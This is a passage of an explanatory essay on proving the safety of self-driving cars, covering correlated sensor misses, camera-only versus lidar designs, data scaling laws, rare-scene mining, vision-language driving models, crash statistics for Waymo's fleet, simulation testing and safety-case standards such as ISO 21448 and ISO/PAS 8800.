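If the misses of two detectors have a correlation of even 0.01, the detectors miss together eleven times as often as they would if their misses were independent. At a correlation of 0.6, the second detector catches only 40% of what the first one misses.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured this correlation for pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs from CIFAR-10. Pairs trained on the same images had correlations of 0.71 to 0.74. Training them on separate images lowered the correlation to between 0.57 and 0.66, while giving them different designs or starting weights made almost no difference. For the images the networks classified most confidently, the correlation was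 close to 1, so a second network was least useful where the first was confidently wrong.

Both networks in each of these pairs processed the same pictures, whereas camera, lidar and radar sense a scene in different ways and so should fail for different reasons. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that the sensors' dangerous errors are approximately independent. Bad weather affects a camera but hardly affects radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but not a camera. Fog and heavy rain affect both camera and lidar, but the camera tends to miss objects while the lidar may report objects that are not there.

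A direct measurement gives a less favourable result. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of 187,544 objects each found. The fourth column below shows the product of the two miss rates.

| Distance | Camera detector misses | Lidar detector misses | Both would miss if independent | Both did miss |
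|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

The figures for all objects imply a correlation of about 0.4 between the two sensors' misses. This is partly because distant objects are hard for both sensors to detect, and within 10 metres the correlation falls to about 0.16. If a correlation of 0.16 also held for two much better detectors that each missed one object in a thousand, both would miss the same object about 160 times in a million.

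The miss rates are far too high to describe a commercial vehicle. They come from open research detectors, and the test includes distant and partly hidden objects. It also counts a badly placed box as a miss, such as a 60-centimetre-wide pedestrian box placed 35 centimetres to one side. The sensors complemented each other, especially for small objects. The camera detector alone found 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks. Even so, adding cameras to a lidar detector of the same family raised its mAP only from 65.5 to 67.5, although the best combined detector that Cao and colleagues tested reached 72.1.

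Other faults affect all sensors at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists data delays and errors in calibration, the record of where each sensor points. If a knock turns a camera by one degree, the software places a person 40 metres away about 70 centimetres to one side, while the camera still appears to work normally. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) recommends splitting the sensors into two channels, one for cameras and one for radar and lidar, each able to drive the car safely on its own. A fault in one channel is then less likely to affect the other, but designers give up some of the accuracy that comes from combining the raw data.

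If engineers could rely on two detectors missing objects independently, they would also need much less testing. Showing with 95% confidence that a system misses no more than one object in a million takes about 3 million test objects without a single miss. With independence, engineers would only have to show a miss rate of no more than one in a thousand for each detector, which takes about 3,700 objects per detector. But they would first have to show that the correlation between the detectors' misses is no higher than about 0.001. By the formula of Gottschalk and colleagues, that takes nearly 4 million objects, which is more than testing the whole system directly.

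With a second detector, designers must also decide what the car should do when the two disagree. If the car brakes whenever either one reports an obstacle, it misses fewer objects but brakes for false detections from both. If it brakes only when both agree, it has fewer false alarms but misses nearly two objects in a thousand, compared with one in a thousand for a single detector. With three independent detectors, the car could brake when any two agree and would miss about three objects in a million.

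### The case for cameras alone

Tesla's cars perceive the road with cameras only, and Musk has dismissed lidar (Carscoops, *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand*, 2026). He has long argued that cameras with good enough software should suffice, because people drive with their eyes and brains and roads are built for them. He has also argued that when radar and cameras disagree, the car has to choose which to rely on, and that developers do better to concentrate on vision.

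The remaining argument is about cost. In *特斯拉被困纯视觉*, a Chinese commentary critical of Tesla, Eastland (2026) writes that the company starts with the least hardware and uses data from millions of customers' cars to make the system safer. Tesla's robotaxis have eight cameras. Waymo, by Eastland's account, starts with plenty of hardware and removes it only where safety does not suffer. Its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, which is 16 fewer cameras and one fewer lidar than the previous generation.

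Human drivers can manage with visible light, but that doesn't show that current software extracts as much from a picture as a person does, or that human performance in low sun or fog is good enough. Better software can't recover what glare has completely hidden, and adding cameras doesn't help much when fog surrounds the car. The nine Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating happened in conditions like these. When two sensors disagree, removing one ends the conflict without showing which was right. A car that keeps both can treat the disagreement as a warning and slow down.

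According to *Musk a qualifié le lidar de « quête vaine »*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, says that camera-only systems reach their safety limit well before they are good enough to drive with nobody at the wheel. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo calls turning driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". Waymo has a commercial interest in this view, as Tesla does in the opposite one.

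Eastland counts about 4,000 driverless Waymo taxis, compared with about 20 Tesla robotaxis operating without a safety driver in June 2026. The companies also differ in their maps, testing and how long they have run driverless services, so the difference in fleet size does not measure the value of lidar. A fairer test would remove the lidar and radar from one developer's system, retrain it, and compare both versions on the same roads.

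### How errors fall as data grows

Developers have measured how driving models improve with more data. The largest study of end-to-end models among those described here is by Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, who work partly at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. They trained the same design on between 10,000 and 4 million recorded examples of human driving, up to about 30,000 hours. The average distance between the planned path and the one the human drove followed a power law:

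error = 0.6833 × (number of examples)^−0.188

Doubling the data lowers the error by about 12%, and halving the error takes about 40 times as much data. In simulation, where the car's steering affected what happened next, the safety score rose quickly at first, but its growth slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 examples.

Zheng and colleagues then kept the total amount of data constant and added examples of two manoeuvres that the model handled badly, one of which was joining a fast main road from a side road. Doubling these examples lowered the error for the manoeuvres by 9.7% to 16.9%, and quadrupling them lowered it by 22.8% to 32.9%. Doubling the rare examples therefore lowered error by roughly the same percentage as doubling the whole dataset, but it required only hundreds or thousands of examples instead of millions. This is good evidence that errors on rare cases fall when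 engineers collect more examples of them. However, it applies only to cases they have already identified, and merging onto a main road is much more ordinary than meeting a person behind a mattress.

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found a lower limit. They trained a simple camera-based model at Nvidia on up to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. They used the resulting curve to estimate how far additional data would reduce the error in the car's predicted position three seconds ahead.

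| Further reduction in error | Additional hours of driving needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 4,000 |
| 3% | About 29,000 |
| 5% | About 273,000 |

According to the same curve, even unlimited data would lower the error by only about 7%. Part of the remaining error is harmless, since two careful drivers don't follow exactly the same path. Part of it came from the model, because a version with a larger image network reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours of data. In simulation, however, the cars left the road after about a kilometre on average, and training on more than 256 hours of data did not increase that distance.

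Waymo's results are more encouraging. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of driving and increased model size, data and computing power together. In simulation, they counted a collision, or progress much faster or slower than the human driver's, as a failure. Failures kept falling, though towards a constant above zero. But the models received the positions of road users and the state of the traffic lights, not camera images or lidar points. The results therefore show improvement in prediction and planning, but do not show whether perception errors fall in the same way.

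None of these curves describes events that are missing from the data. The earlier long-tail example assumed that all kinds of rare event were equally rare. Suppose instead that some kinds occur once in a million kilometres and others once in 10 million, 100 million or a billion, and that each group accounts for a quarter of all rare events. A car still meets a rare event every 1,000 kilometres on average. If engineers collect 10 million kilometres of data, the car meets a kind missing from the data about every 1,800 kilometres. If they collect 100 million, that rises to about every 3,100 kilometres. Ten times as much data therefore cuts the rate of such encounters by less than half, even if one example of each kind is enough to learn from.

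More data can also fail to reduce the number of objects that two sensors both miss. Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss one object in 1,000, and half of each detector's misses are unfamiliar objects that the other misses too. If more ordinary data removed all the other misses, each detector's miss rate would halve, but both would still miss the same one object in 2,000.

### Finding rare scenes and making them up

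A large fleet records far more driving than people can watch, so developers use software to search for unusual scenes. *nuReasoning* (2026) cuts recordings into 30-second clips and has a general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, score each one from 1 to 10. A clip counts as valuable only if something unusual made the car brake, swerve, wait or otherwise change its behaviour. This removes many irrelevant oddities, but it also gives a low score to a dangerous object that the driver failed to notice. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) instead searches written descriptions of scenes and ranks the things mentioned by rarity, so it can't rank an object that nobody described.

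Developers can also generate scenes that are scarce in their recordings. *FPD-Drive* (2026) adds 158,800 generated scenes to about 240,000 existing ones, and nearly all of the new scenes show left or right turns, which are too rare in recorded driving. *M4World* (2026) covers a more unusual case, a lorry carrying trees. Its model generated many clips from only a few real ones. Training a detector on the generated clips substantially improved its recall for such lorries, while its score on ordinary scenes stayed about the same.

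Generating artificial images can turn one incident into thousands of training examples within days, much faster than waiting for a fleet to encounter the same situation again. Engineers still have to choose what to generate, and *M4World* notes that developers usually define rare cases one by one, after a specific failure. A detector trained on generated images of lorries may also learn peculiarities of the generating model's output that real lorries lack.

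### Models that have seen more than roads

A vision-language model learns from a huge collection of pictures and text, most of which has nothing to do with driving. It can therefore name a mattress or a dinosaur costume even if no driving data set has a class for either. Developers adapt such models to driving by training them further on recorded trips, so that they produce a planned path and often a written explanation. This further training can erase some of the model's general knowledge. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* presents a test of this forgetting that uses 1,000 rare scenes from 15 sources.

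*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed independent test of how such models drive in rare situations. It uses 1,000 scenarios recorded over two years, including road closures, accidents, construction zones and bad weather. A planned path earns the maximum of 10 points if it resembles an expert's, 7 if it is the right path at the wrong speed, 4 if it is reasonable but ignores the navigation instruction, and 0 if it leads to a crash, with deductions for jerky driving. The last column gives the share of scenarios in which the planned path included every action stated in the model's explanation.

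| Model | Average score | Path matches explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 (driving model that explains itself) | 5.06 | 14% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (the same) | 4.69 | 16% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (robotics model) | 4.40 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (general-purpose) | 4.18 | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (general-purpose) | 4.05 | 39% |
| DMAD (end-to-end, no explanation) | 3.52 | |
| UniAD (end-to-end, no explanation) | 3.29 | |
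| AutoVLA (driving model that explains itself) | 3.13 | 29% |

General knowledge seems to help, since two general-purpose models with no driving-specific training did better than the older end-to-end models. But the gain is uneven. AutoVLA came last in this table even though it produces explanations, and UniAD and Alpamayo 2 had the same median score of 3.5, so Alpamayo 2's higher average comes from only some of the scenarios. The test does not simulate how other road users would react. Stronger general-purpose models have appeared since, but a car needs one that can answer within a fraction of a second.

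Wagner and colleagues argue that the main obstacle has long been decisions in rare situations rather than perception, which fits most of the road incidents described earlier. In one of their examples, a model's explanation is that the right side of its lane is closed ahead and that it will slow down and steer slightly left, but its planned path continues straight at the same speed. For eight of the ten models that gave explanations, following the stated actions would have raised the average score. Alpamayo 2 was an exception. Its planned path was usually better than its explanation, and hiding the explanation from the part of the model that plans the path hardly changed the score, from 5.06 to 5.10. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the car will act sensibly.

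Language models give engineers a new way to state requirements. An engineer can write "do not enter a lane that workers have closed" without listing every form a closure can take, and a model trained on general text and pictures will apply the sentence to many closures that nobody listed. But the grounding problem remains, because the program now has to recognise "closed" instead of "leg" or "torso". The model's weights determine which lanes it classifies as closed, and engineers can find that out only by testing it on examples. If it classifies a lane blocked by a lorry with a flashing arrow as open, the car will drive in even though the written requirement is correct.

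## What road miles and simulation can prove

Engineers can count how often the finished car crashes even though they cannot write down the correct output for every scene. They can recognise a collision without defining a pedestrian or inspecting the neural network. But serious crashes are rare, so engineers need a great many miles to measure how often they happen, and those miles have to resemble the ones the car will drive later.

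### Miles without a death

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of a fatal crash in every mile. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn). If a car with rate p would have only a 5% chance of a clean record over n miles, then a clean record of that length is evidence, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is below p. For any confidence level C,

n = −ln(1 − C) / p

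At 95% confidence, −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, so the distance is about 3/p.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied this to the American fatality rate of 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They found that cars would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million kilometres) without a death. A hundred test cars driving nonstop at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, then had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously in six years. Injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough for the same test. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars.

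Even a car half as deadly as the average human driver would probably fail the test, because it would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

### When crashes do happen

If k deaths occur, engineers look for the expected number m at which k or fewer would happen only 5% of the time:

Σ e^(−m) mⁱ / i! = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

The distance is then n = m/p. With the same fatality rate as before:

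| Deaths during the test | m | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

The same calculation gives an upper limit on the crash rate for an existing record. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the company's first 7.14 million driverless miles, which means three crashes. Three crashes correspond to m = 7.75, so the true rate was below 7.75 / 7.14, or 1.09 per million miles, at 95% confidence. The human rate they used was 2.80, so three crashes were enough to show a clear difference but not to measure it precisely. Kusano and colleagues put the reduction at 85%, while *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) quotes their result as 80%, the reduction that four crashes would have given.

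A fleet needs far fewer miles to show that it is safer than human drivers if the difference is large. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a fatality rate 20% below the human rate would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. A fleet with a rate 80% below the human rate would have an 87% chance of passing the 578-million-mile test in the table.

### Unchanged software and familiar roads

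These calculations assume that every mile carries the same risk of a crash, independent of the other miles. In practice, the software changes, the fleet moves to new places, and crashes can cluster.

Engineers often change a commercial fleet's software. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) and related posts argue that a developer should not normally take credit for miles driven before the last change that could affect safety. A repair can introduce a new fault, so the count returns to zero unless engineers have other evidence that the repair did not do so. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, arguing that splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group and that recent miles dominate the total. The pooled figure is a fair measure of how well the company has managed its releases on average, but it does not show that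 the latest release is safe.

Waymo's cars drive about 17 million miles a month. Human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes over that distance, while Waymo's cars average about 11. So if Waymo changed the software every month, a month's record would be enough to confirm that the new version still had far fewer injury crashes than people do. But it couldn't reliably show that the new version was 20% worse than the old one, because the expected number of crashes would rise only from 11 to 14, and a month's count often varies by more than that through chance alone.

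In Atlanta, for example, a new city for its fleet, Waymo (2026) reports statistically significant reductions in injury crashes and airbag deployments after 5.4 million miles. By June 2026 the fleet had driven 8.6 million miles there without a crash that caused a serious injury. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have had a 15% chance of none (e^(−1.9)), so the "100% reduction" Waymo lists for Atlanta is so far only weak evidence that its vehicles have fewer of these crashes. Waymo's record in other cities makes a good result in Atlanta more likely, but only to the extent that Atlanta resembles them.

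Crashes may not be independent either, because every car in a fleet runs the same software. Koopman, Kane and Black mention floods, blizzards and Halloween costumes, which can expose many cars to the same unusual scene on the same day. If a fleet has 12 independent crashes, engineers can rule out a true average above about 19 crashes for that distance. If the 12 crashes came in three groups of four, engineers can rule out only an average above about 31, because they have in effect observed three events.

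The human support available to a fleet can also change. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, calls current robotaxi services a hybrid of computer and human driver, because remote assistants help when a car's software is uncertain. A crash record therefore covers the car and its assistants together, and would be a poor guide to safety on a day when a power cut left hundreds of cars requesting help at once.

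### When most surprises are new

Engineers also learn from road miles what to repair. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued since 2018 that such repairs may do little good if the long tail is heavy enough. His *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) describes two hypothetical cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once in a million miles and are each tested for a billion miles.

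| | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen at least once | Practically all | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after repairing every kind seen | Practically no surprises left | 1.01 million |

The two cars perform equally well in the test. The second car's engineers do about as much repair work as the first's, or much more, yet their car is hardly any safer afterwards. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that repeatedly driving cars and fixing their failures may never make them acceptably safe, and that cars must also be able to detect unexpected situations and stay safe in them.

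Engineers can estimate which of the two cars theirs resembles. A method that the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's uses the events seen exactly once:

chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / all surprises seen

Suppose a fleet records 20 dangerous surprises. If they fall into five kinds, each seen four times, the estimate is 0/20, and repairing those five kinds should remove most of the danger. If instead 14 kinds appear once each and two appear three times each, the estimate is 14/20. Engineers could repair all 16 kinds perfectly and still expect about 70% of the surprises to remain.

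The answer depends on what counts as a kind. Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes in 2026 were one frequent problem if all such lanes are one kind, but if each layout of cones and signs is a separate kind, many kinds may have appeared only once. The grouping that matters is the network's, which can also be broader than a person's. Koopman's team once tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. A safety engineer would probably have listed a child in a yellow raincoat and a road worker in a yellow vest as separate cases, but one set of new training examples might have helped with both. Koopman also warns that retraining sometimes fails to fix even the case it was meant for.

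The heavy tail of rare surprises limits what repairs can achieve, but the crash rate is still a valid measure. A fleet meets new kinds of surprise at their natural frequency as it drives, and any crashes they cause are counted. If its crash rate is low enough, the fleet can therefore be acceptably safe on similar roads even when most of the failures in the tail haven't been fixed.

### What Waymo's fleet has shown

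Waymo's *Safety Impact* page lists 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares the number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo shows its confidence intervals in graphs. The intervals below are calculated from the crash counts, using an exact method for rare events and treating the human rate as known.

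| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |

Chance cannot explain differences this large, but errors in the human benchmark might explain part of them. Waymo builds the benchmark from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also has to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022, the United States had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet with 3.3 crashes per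 million miles would be average, but it would look about 1.8 times as dangerous as human drivers if compared with the crash rate.

About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, according to a federal estimate, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably biases those comparisons slightly against its cars.

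The human benchmark also explains most of the variation in the reduction between cities. Waymo's cars had similar injury crash rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. But the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49, so the reductions are 90% and 65%.

The human benchmark for robotaxis includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so one can ask whether robotaxis should have to beat a stricter one. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports on a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models with modern safety features, so newer cars account for little of the gap. No such comparison exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records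 how many miles they drive.

Professional drivers may set a much higher standard. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, estimated that New York's taxis had seven crashes with a death or serious injury in 941 million miles, or one in 134 million. Waymo's three crashes in 271 million miles work out to one in 90 million, but three are too few to show whether the two rates really differ. The taxi rate is also nearly 30 times lower than Waymo's benchmark for ordinary drivers, a gap so wide that the two sources probably count different things.

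### Independent checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that IIHS researchers took the crash reports companies had filed with the federal government, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and judged which of the rest an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Only 22% qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is 68% lower, or between 60% and 76% lower allowing for chance. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own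 figure.

The results varied by city. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had only just started, its rate was 4% higher than the human one. The study depended on the researchers' judgement about what people report, and on mileage that Waymo supplied voluntarily. Other companies publish no comparable mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. IIHS considers the federal reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

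*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human crashes, which doesn't require mileage data. This comparison cannot show whether driverless cars crash less, but it can check part of Waymo's account. If intersection crashes have fallen more than other types, as Waymo reports, they should make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The paper's results are consistent with Waymo's on this point.

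Raw crash counts are a poor measure of safety while a fleet is growing. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled while its crash rate per mile fell.

### Deaths, freeways and small groups

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to show that they have far fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the city streets where they operate, but not enough to show whether they have a lower death rate. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles, and Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category because it cannot yet show a significant difference. Its fleet now adds about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace it would reach 578 million around the end of 2027, enough to show a rate below the 2013 national rate if no more than two people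 had died. But the national figure includes rural roads and freeways, so a fair test needs a fatality rate for city streets. CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) argues that proof across many environments will take billions of miles in a wider range of settings.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, because its cars have driven too little on them. So the entries into closed freeway lanes would not have changed the results for city streets, even if somebody had been hurt. The entries would not appear in any crash statistics either, because they caused no collisions.

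Crash counts can hide a weakness with a small group, just as a detector's average score can. Suppose that one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair, and that human drivers are as likely to injure a wheelchair user as any other pedestrian. Of the 93 pedestrian crashes expected at the human rate, about 0.5 would involve a wheelchair user. If Waymo's cars were five times as dangerous to wheelchair users as human drivers are, there would still be a 10% chance of no such crash in 271 million miles, and one or two such crashes would hardly change the total. This is one reason Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, treats a net reduction in harm as only a starting point.

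A very rare failure could also outweigh everything in the record. If a fault killed ten people once every 500 million miles on average, it would add two deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the human rate. There is a 58% chance that such a fault would not appear in 271 million miles.

### Simulated miles

In a simulator, engineers can produce rare events on demand. O'Kelly and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation*, used a technique called importance sampling, in which the simulator shows dangerous situations far more often than they occur and then corrects for this in the result. Suppose that in one mile out of 100,000 a person steps out from behind a van. The simulator includes such a person in every second mile, 50,000 times too often, so each crash counts as only 1/50,000 of a crash. If the car hits the person 50 times in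 10,000 simulated miles, the estimated rate is

50 × (1/50,000) / 10,000 = 1 crash in 10 million miles

Without this technique, a simulator would have to cover an average of 10 million miles to produce one such crash. In a motorway scenario, O'Kelly and colleagues found that their version needed between a twentieth and a half as much simulation as plain random sampling.

The correction requires knowing how often people step out from behind vans. If they do it ten times as often as the engineers assumed, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate. A scene the traffic model cannot generate never appears, however many miles the computer simulates. Koopman, Kane and Black therefore argue that simulation does not reduce the miles of observation needed to discover rare events, though people can do much of that driving in ordinary cars.

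Many simulations also leave out perception. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes, and estimated one crash every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. But the simulator supplied the true positions of all road users and the true state of the traffic lights, so the planner never received a pedestrian label that kept changing, as Uber's planner did in Tempe. The estimate therefore covers only planning errors, and engineers would need Autoware's record on real roads to know how accurate it is even for those.

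Waymo has driven too few miles to study deaths from its road data, so it has used simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software does not repeat the errors that kill people now, but little evidence about errors that people do not make. Koopman, Kane and Black call this the human filter. Crash records contain the situations that human drivers failed to handle, and an automated car may handle all of those but fail in one that people manage every day without noticing.

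### Coverage without a complete list

Scenario testing replaces random miles with a planned set of situations. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) cites an international standard for it, ISO 34502. Engineers describe each situation by features such as the car's speed, the lighting and a pedestrian's clothing, then measure coverage, the share of possible situations they have tested.

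With ten features and five values for each, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly 10 million. Engineers can reduce the work by requiring only that every pair of values from different features, such as "night" and "dark coat", appear together in at least one test. A few dozen well-chosen tests can achieve this. Coverage is measured only against the listed features, so it can reach 100% even if nobody thought to list "carrying a mattress".

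Koopman describes two scenes that contain the same objects, a person, a pole and a stop sign, but require different behavior from the car. In the first, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, and the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. In the second, a road worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, and the car must wait until the worker turns the sign. A test plan that only checked off objects, even all the right ones, would treat the second scene as already covered by the first.

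Recordings of real traffic give a more realistic measure of how often vehicles will meet new situations. Engineers can sort, say, 10,000 recorded conflicts into kinds and apply Good's estimate. If 30 of them are the only examples of their kind, about 0.3% of future conflicts will be of kinds not in the recordings. For a fleet that makes half a million trips a week with one conflict on each, that is about 1,500 such conflicts a week. Most will probably be harmless, but the estimate does not distinguish them from the rest.

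A test set becomes less useful with repeated use. When engineers repair the software until it passes, they remove the faults that those tests can find, but the remaining faults may appear in scenes that differ only slightly from the tested ones. Software testers call this the pesticide paradox, after insects that survive a poison. A passing score is most informative on scenarios that the developers have never used.

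### Whether synthetic pictures cause the same mistakes

To test perception, a simulator has to produce the camera images and laser points that a real scene would have produced. In the notation used earlier, it replaces the sensor S with an artificial version S′. Engineers need the detector to fail on S′(w) for the same states of the world w in which it fails on S(w), so it isn't enough for the images to look real to people.

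A simulator can match a detector's real-world error rate without showing which scenes the detector will get wrong. Suppose engineers rebuild 10,000 recorded pedestrians in a simulator, and the detector misses 200 of the real ones and 200 of the synthetic ones. If the detector misses only 40 pedestrians in both versions, the simulation reproduces just one in five of the real failures, and its other 160 failures do not occur on the road. An overlap of 40 is much better than the four or so expected by chance, but it is a weak basis for deciding that a particular scene is safe.

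A synthetic scene may cause failures that the real one would not, because detectors can depend heavily on fine texture, which is difficult to imitate exactly. A simulator may also miss failures that would occur on the road, for example if its lidar returns a clean echo from a wet black coat that would absorb most of a real beam.

Engineers can check a simulator against reality only where they have real recordings, usually of ordinary scenes. For a person carrying a mattress at dusk, they have to assume that a simulator that works for ordinary pedestrians also works for this one. They can test that assumption by staging the scene on a closed track, which costs more but gives real sensor data. They can restage the few hundred scenes that the detector got wrong in simulation to find out which failures are real, but they can't restage the millions it got right. Those millions include any scenes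 that the detector handles correctly in simulation but would get wrong on a real road.

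## Safety cases and approval without a complete specification

Engineers can argue in a safety case that a car is safe enough even though they cannot verify its pedestrian detector against a complete specification. The safety case divides this claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, such as test results, simulations or a record of road miles. Several standards now describe what a safety case has to cover, and some regulators are starting to base approval on one.

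### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a person crosses in daylight and the car stops | Area 2: low sun hides a person, and engineers know that the detector often fails |
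| Unknown | Area 4: a person crosses on a unicycle, which nobody considered, and the car stops | Area 3: a person crosses behind a mattress, which nobody considered, and the car drives on |

The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the process as a loop. Engineers test the car in the known hazardous scenarios and change its design where it fails. They then look for unknown ones. Each one they find moves into area 2, so a good search enlarges that area until the engineers fix the new failures. Finally, they estimate how likely the car is to meet hazardous scenarios they have not found. One possible tool for this is Good's estimate, which is based on events seen only once.

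How much risk is acceptable is a separate decision. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists several principles that developers use with ISO 21448, including that a new system must be at least as safe as what it replaces and that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. The paper gives one undesired event in a million kilometres as an example target. Showing by road driving alone that a system meets this target would take about 3 million kilometres without such an event.

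Learned perception makes the border between the areas hard to draw. Engineers describe scenarios in words, and "a person crosses in daylight" also describes the person behind the mattress. After a thousand successful tests, engineers may put that scenario in area 1 even though it contains scenes in which the detector fails. The division helps organise the work, but engineers still need evidence that a scenario belongs in area 1.

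### What the newer standards add

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for components that use AI. According to Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm, developers following ISO/PAS 8800 should derive safety requirements for the AI system and link each one to requirements for the data. An engineer should be able to trace a requirement such as "detect people at night" to the night pictures that support it, or trace a set of pictures back to the requirement it serves. The standard also covers analysis of possible errors, testing of the component alone and within the larger system, and monitoring after release. Developers must approve a modified AI system again before it returns to use.

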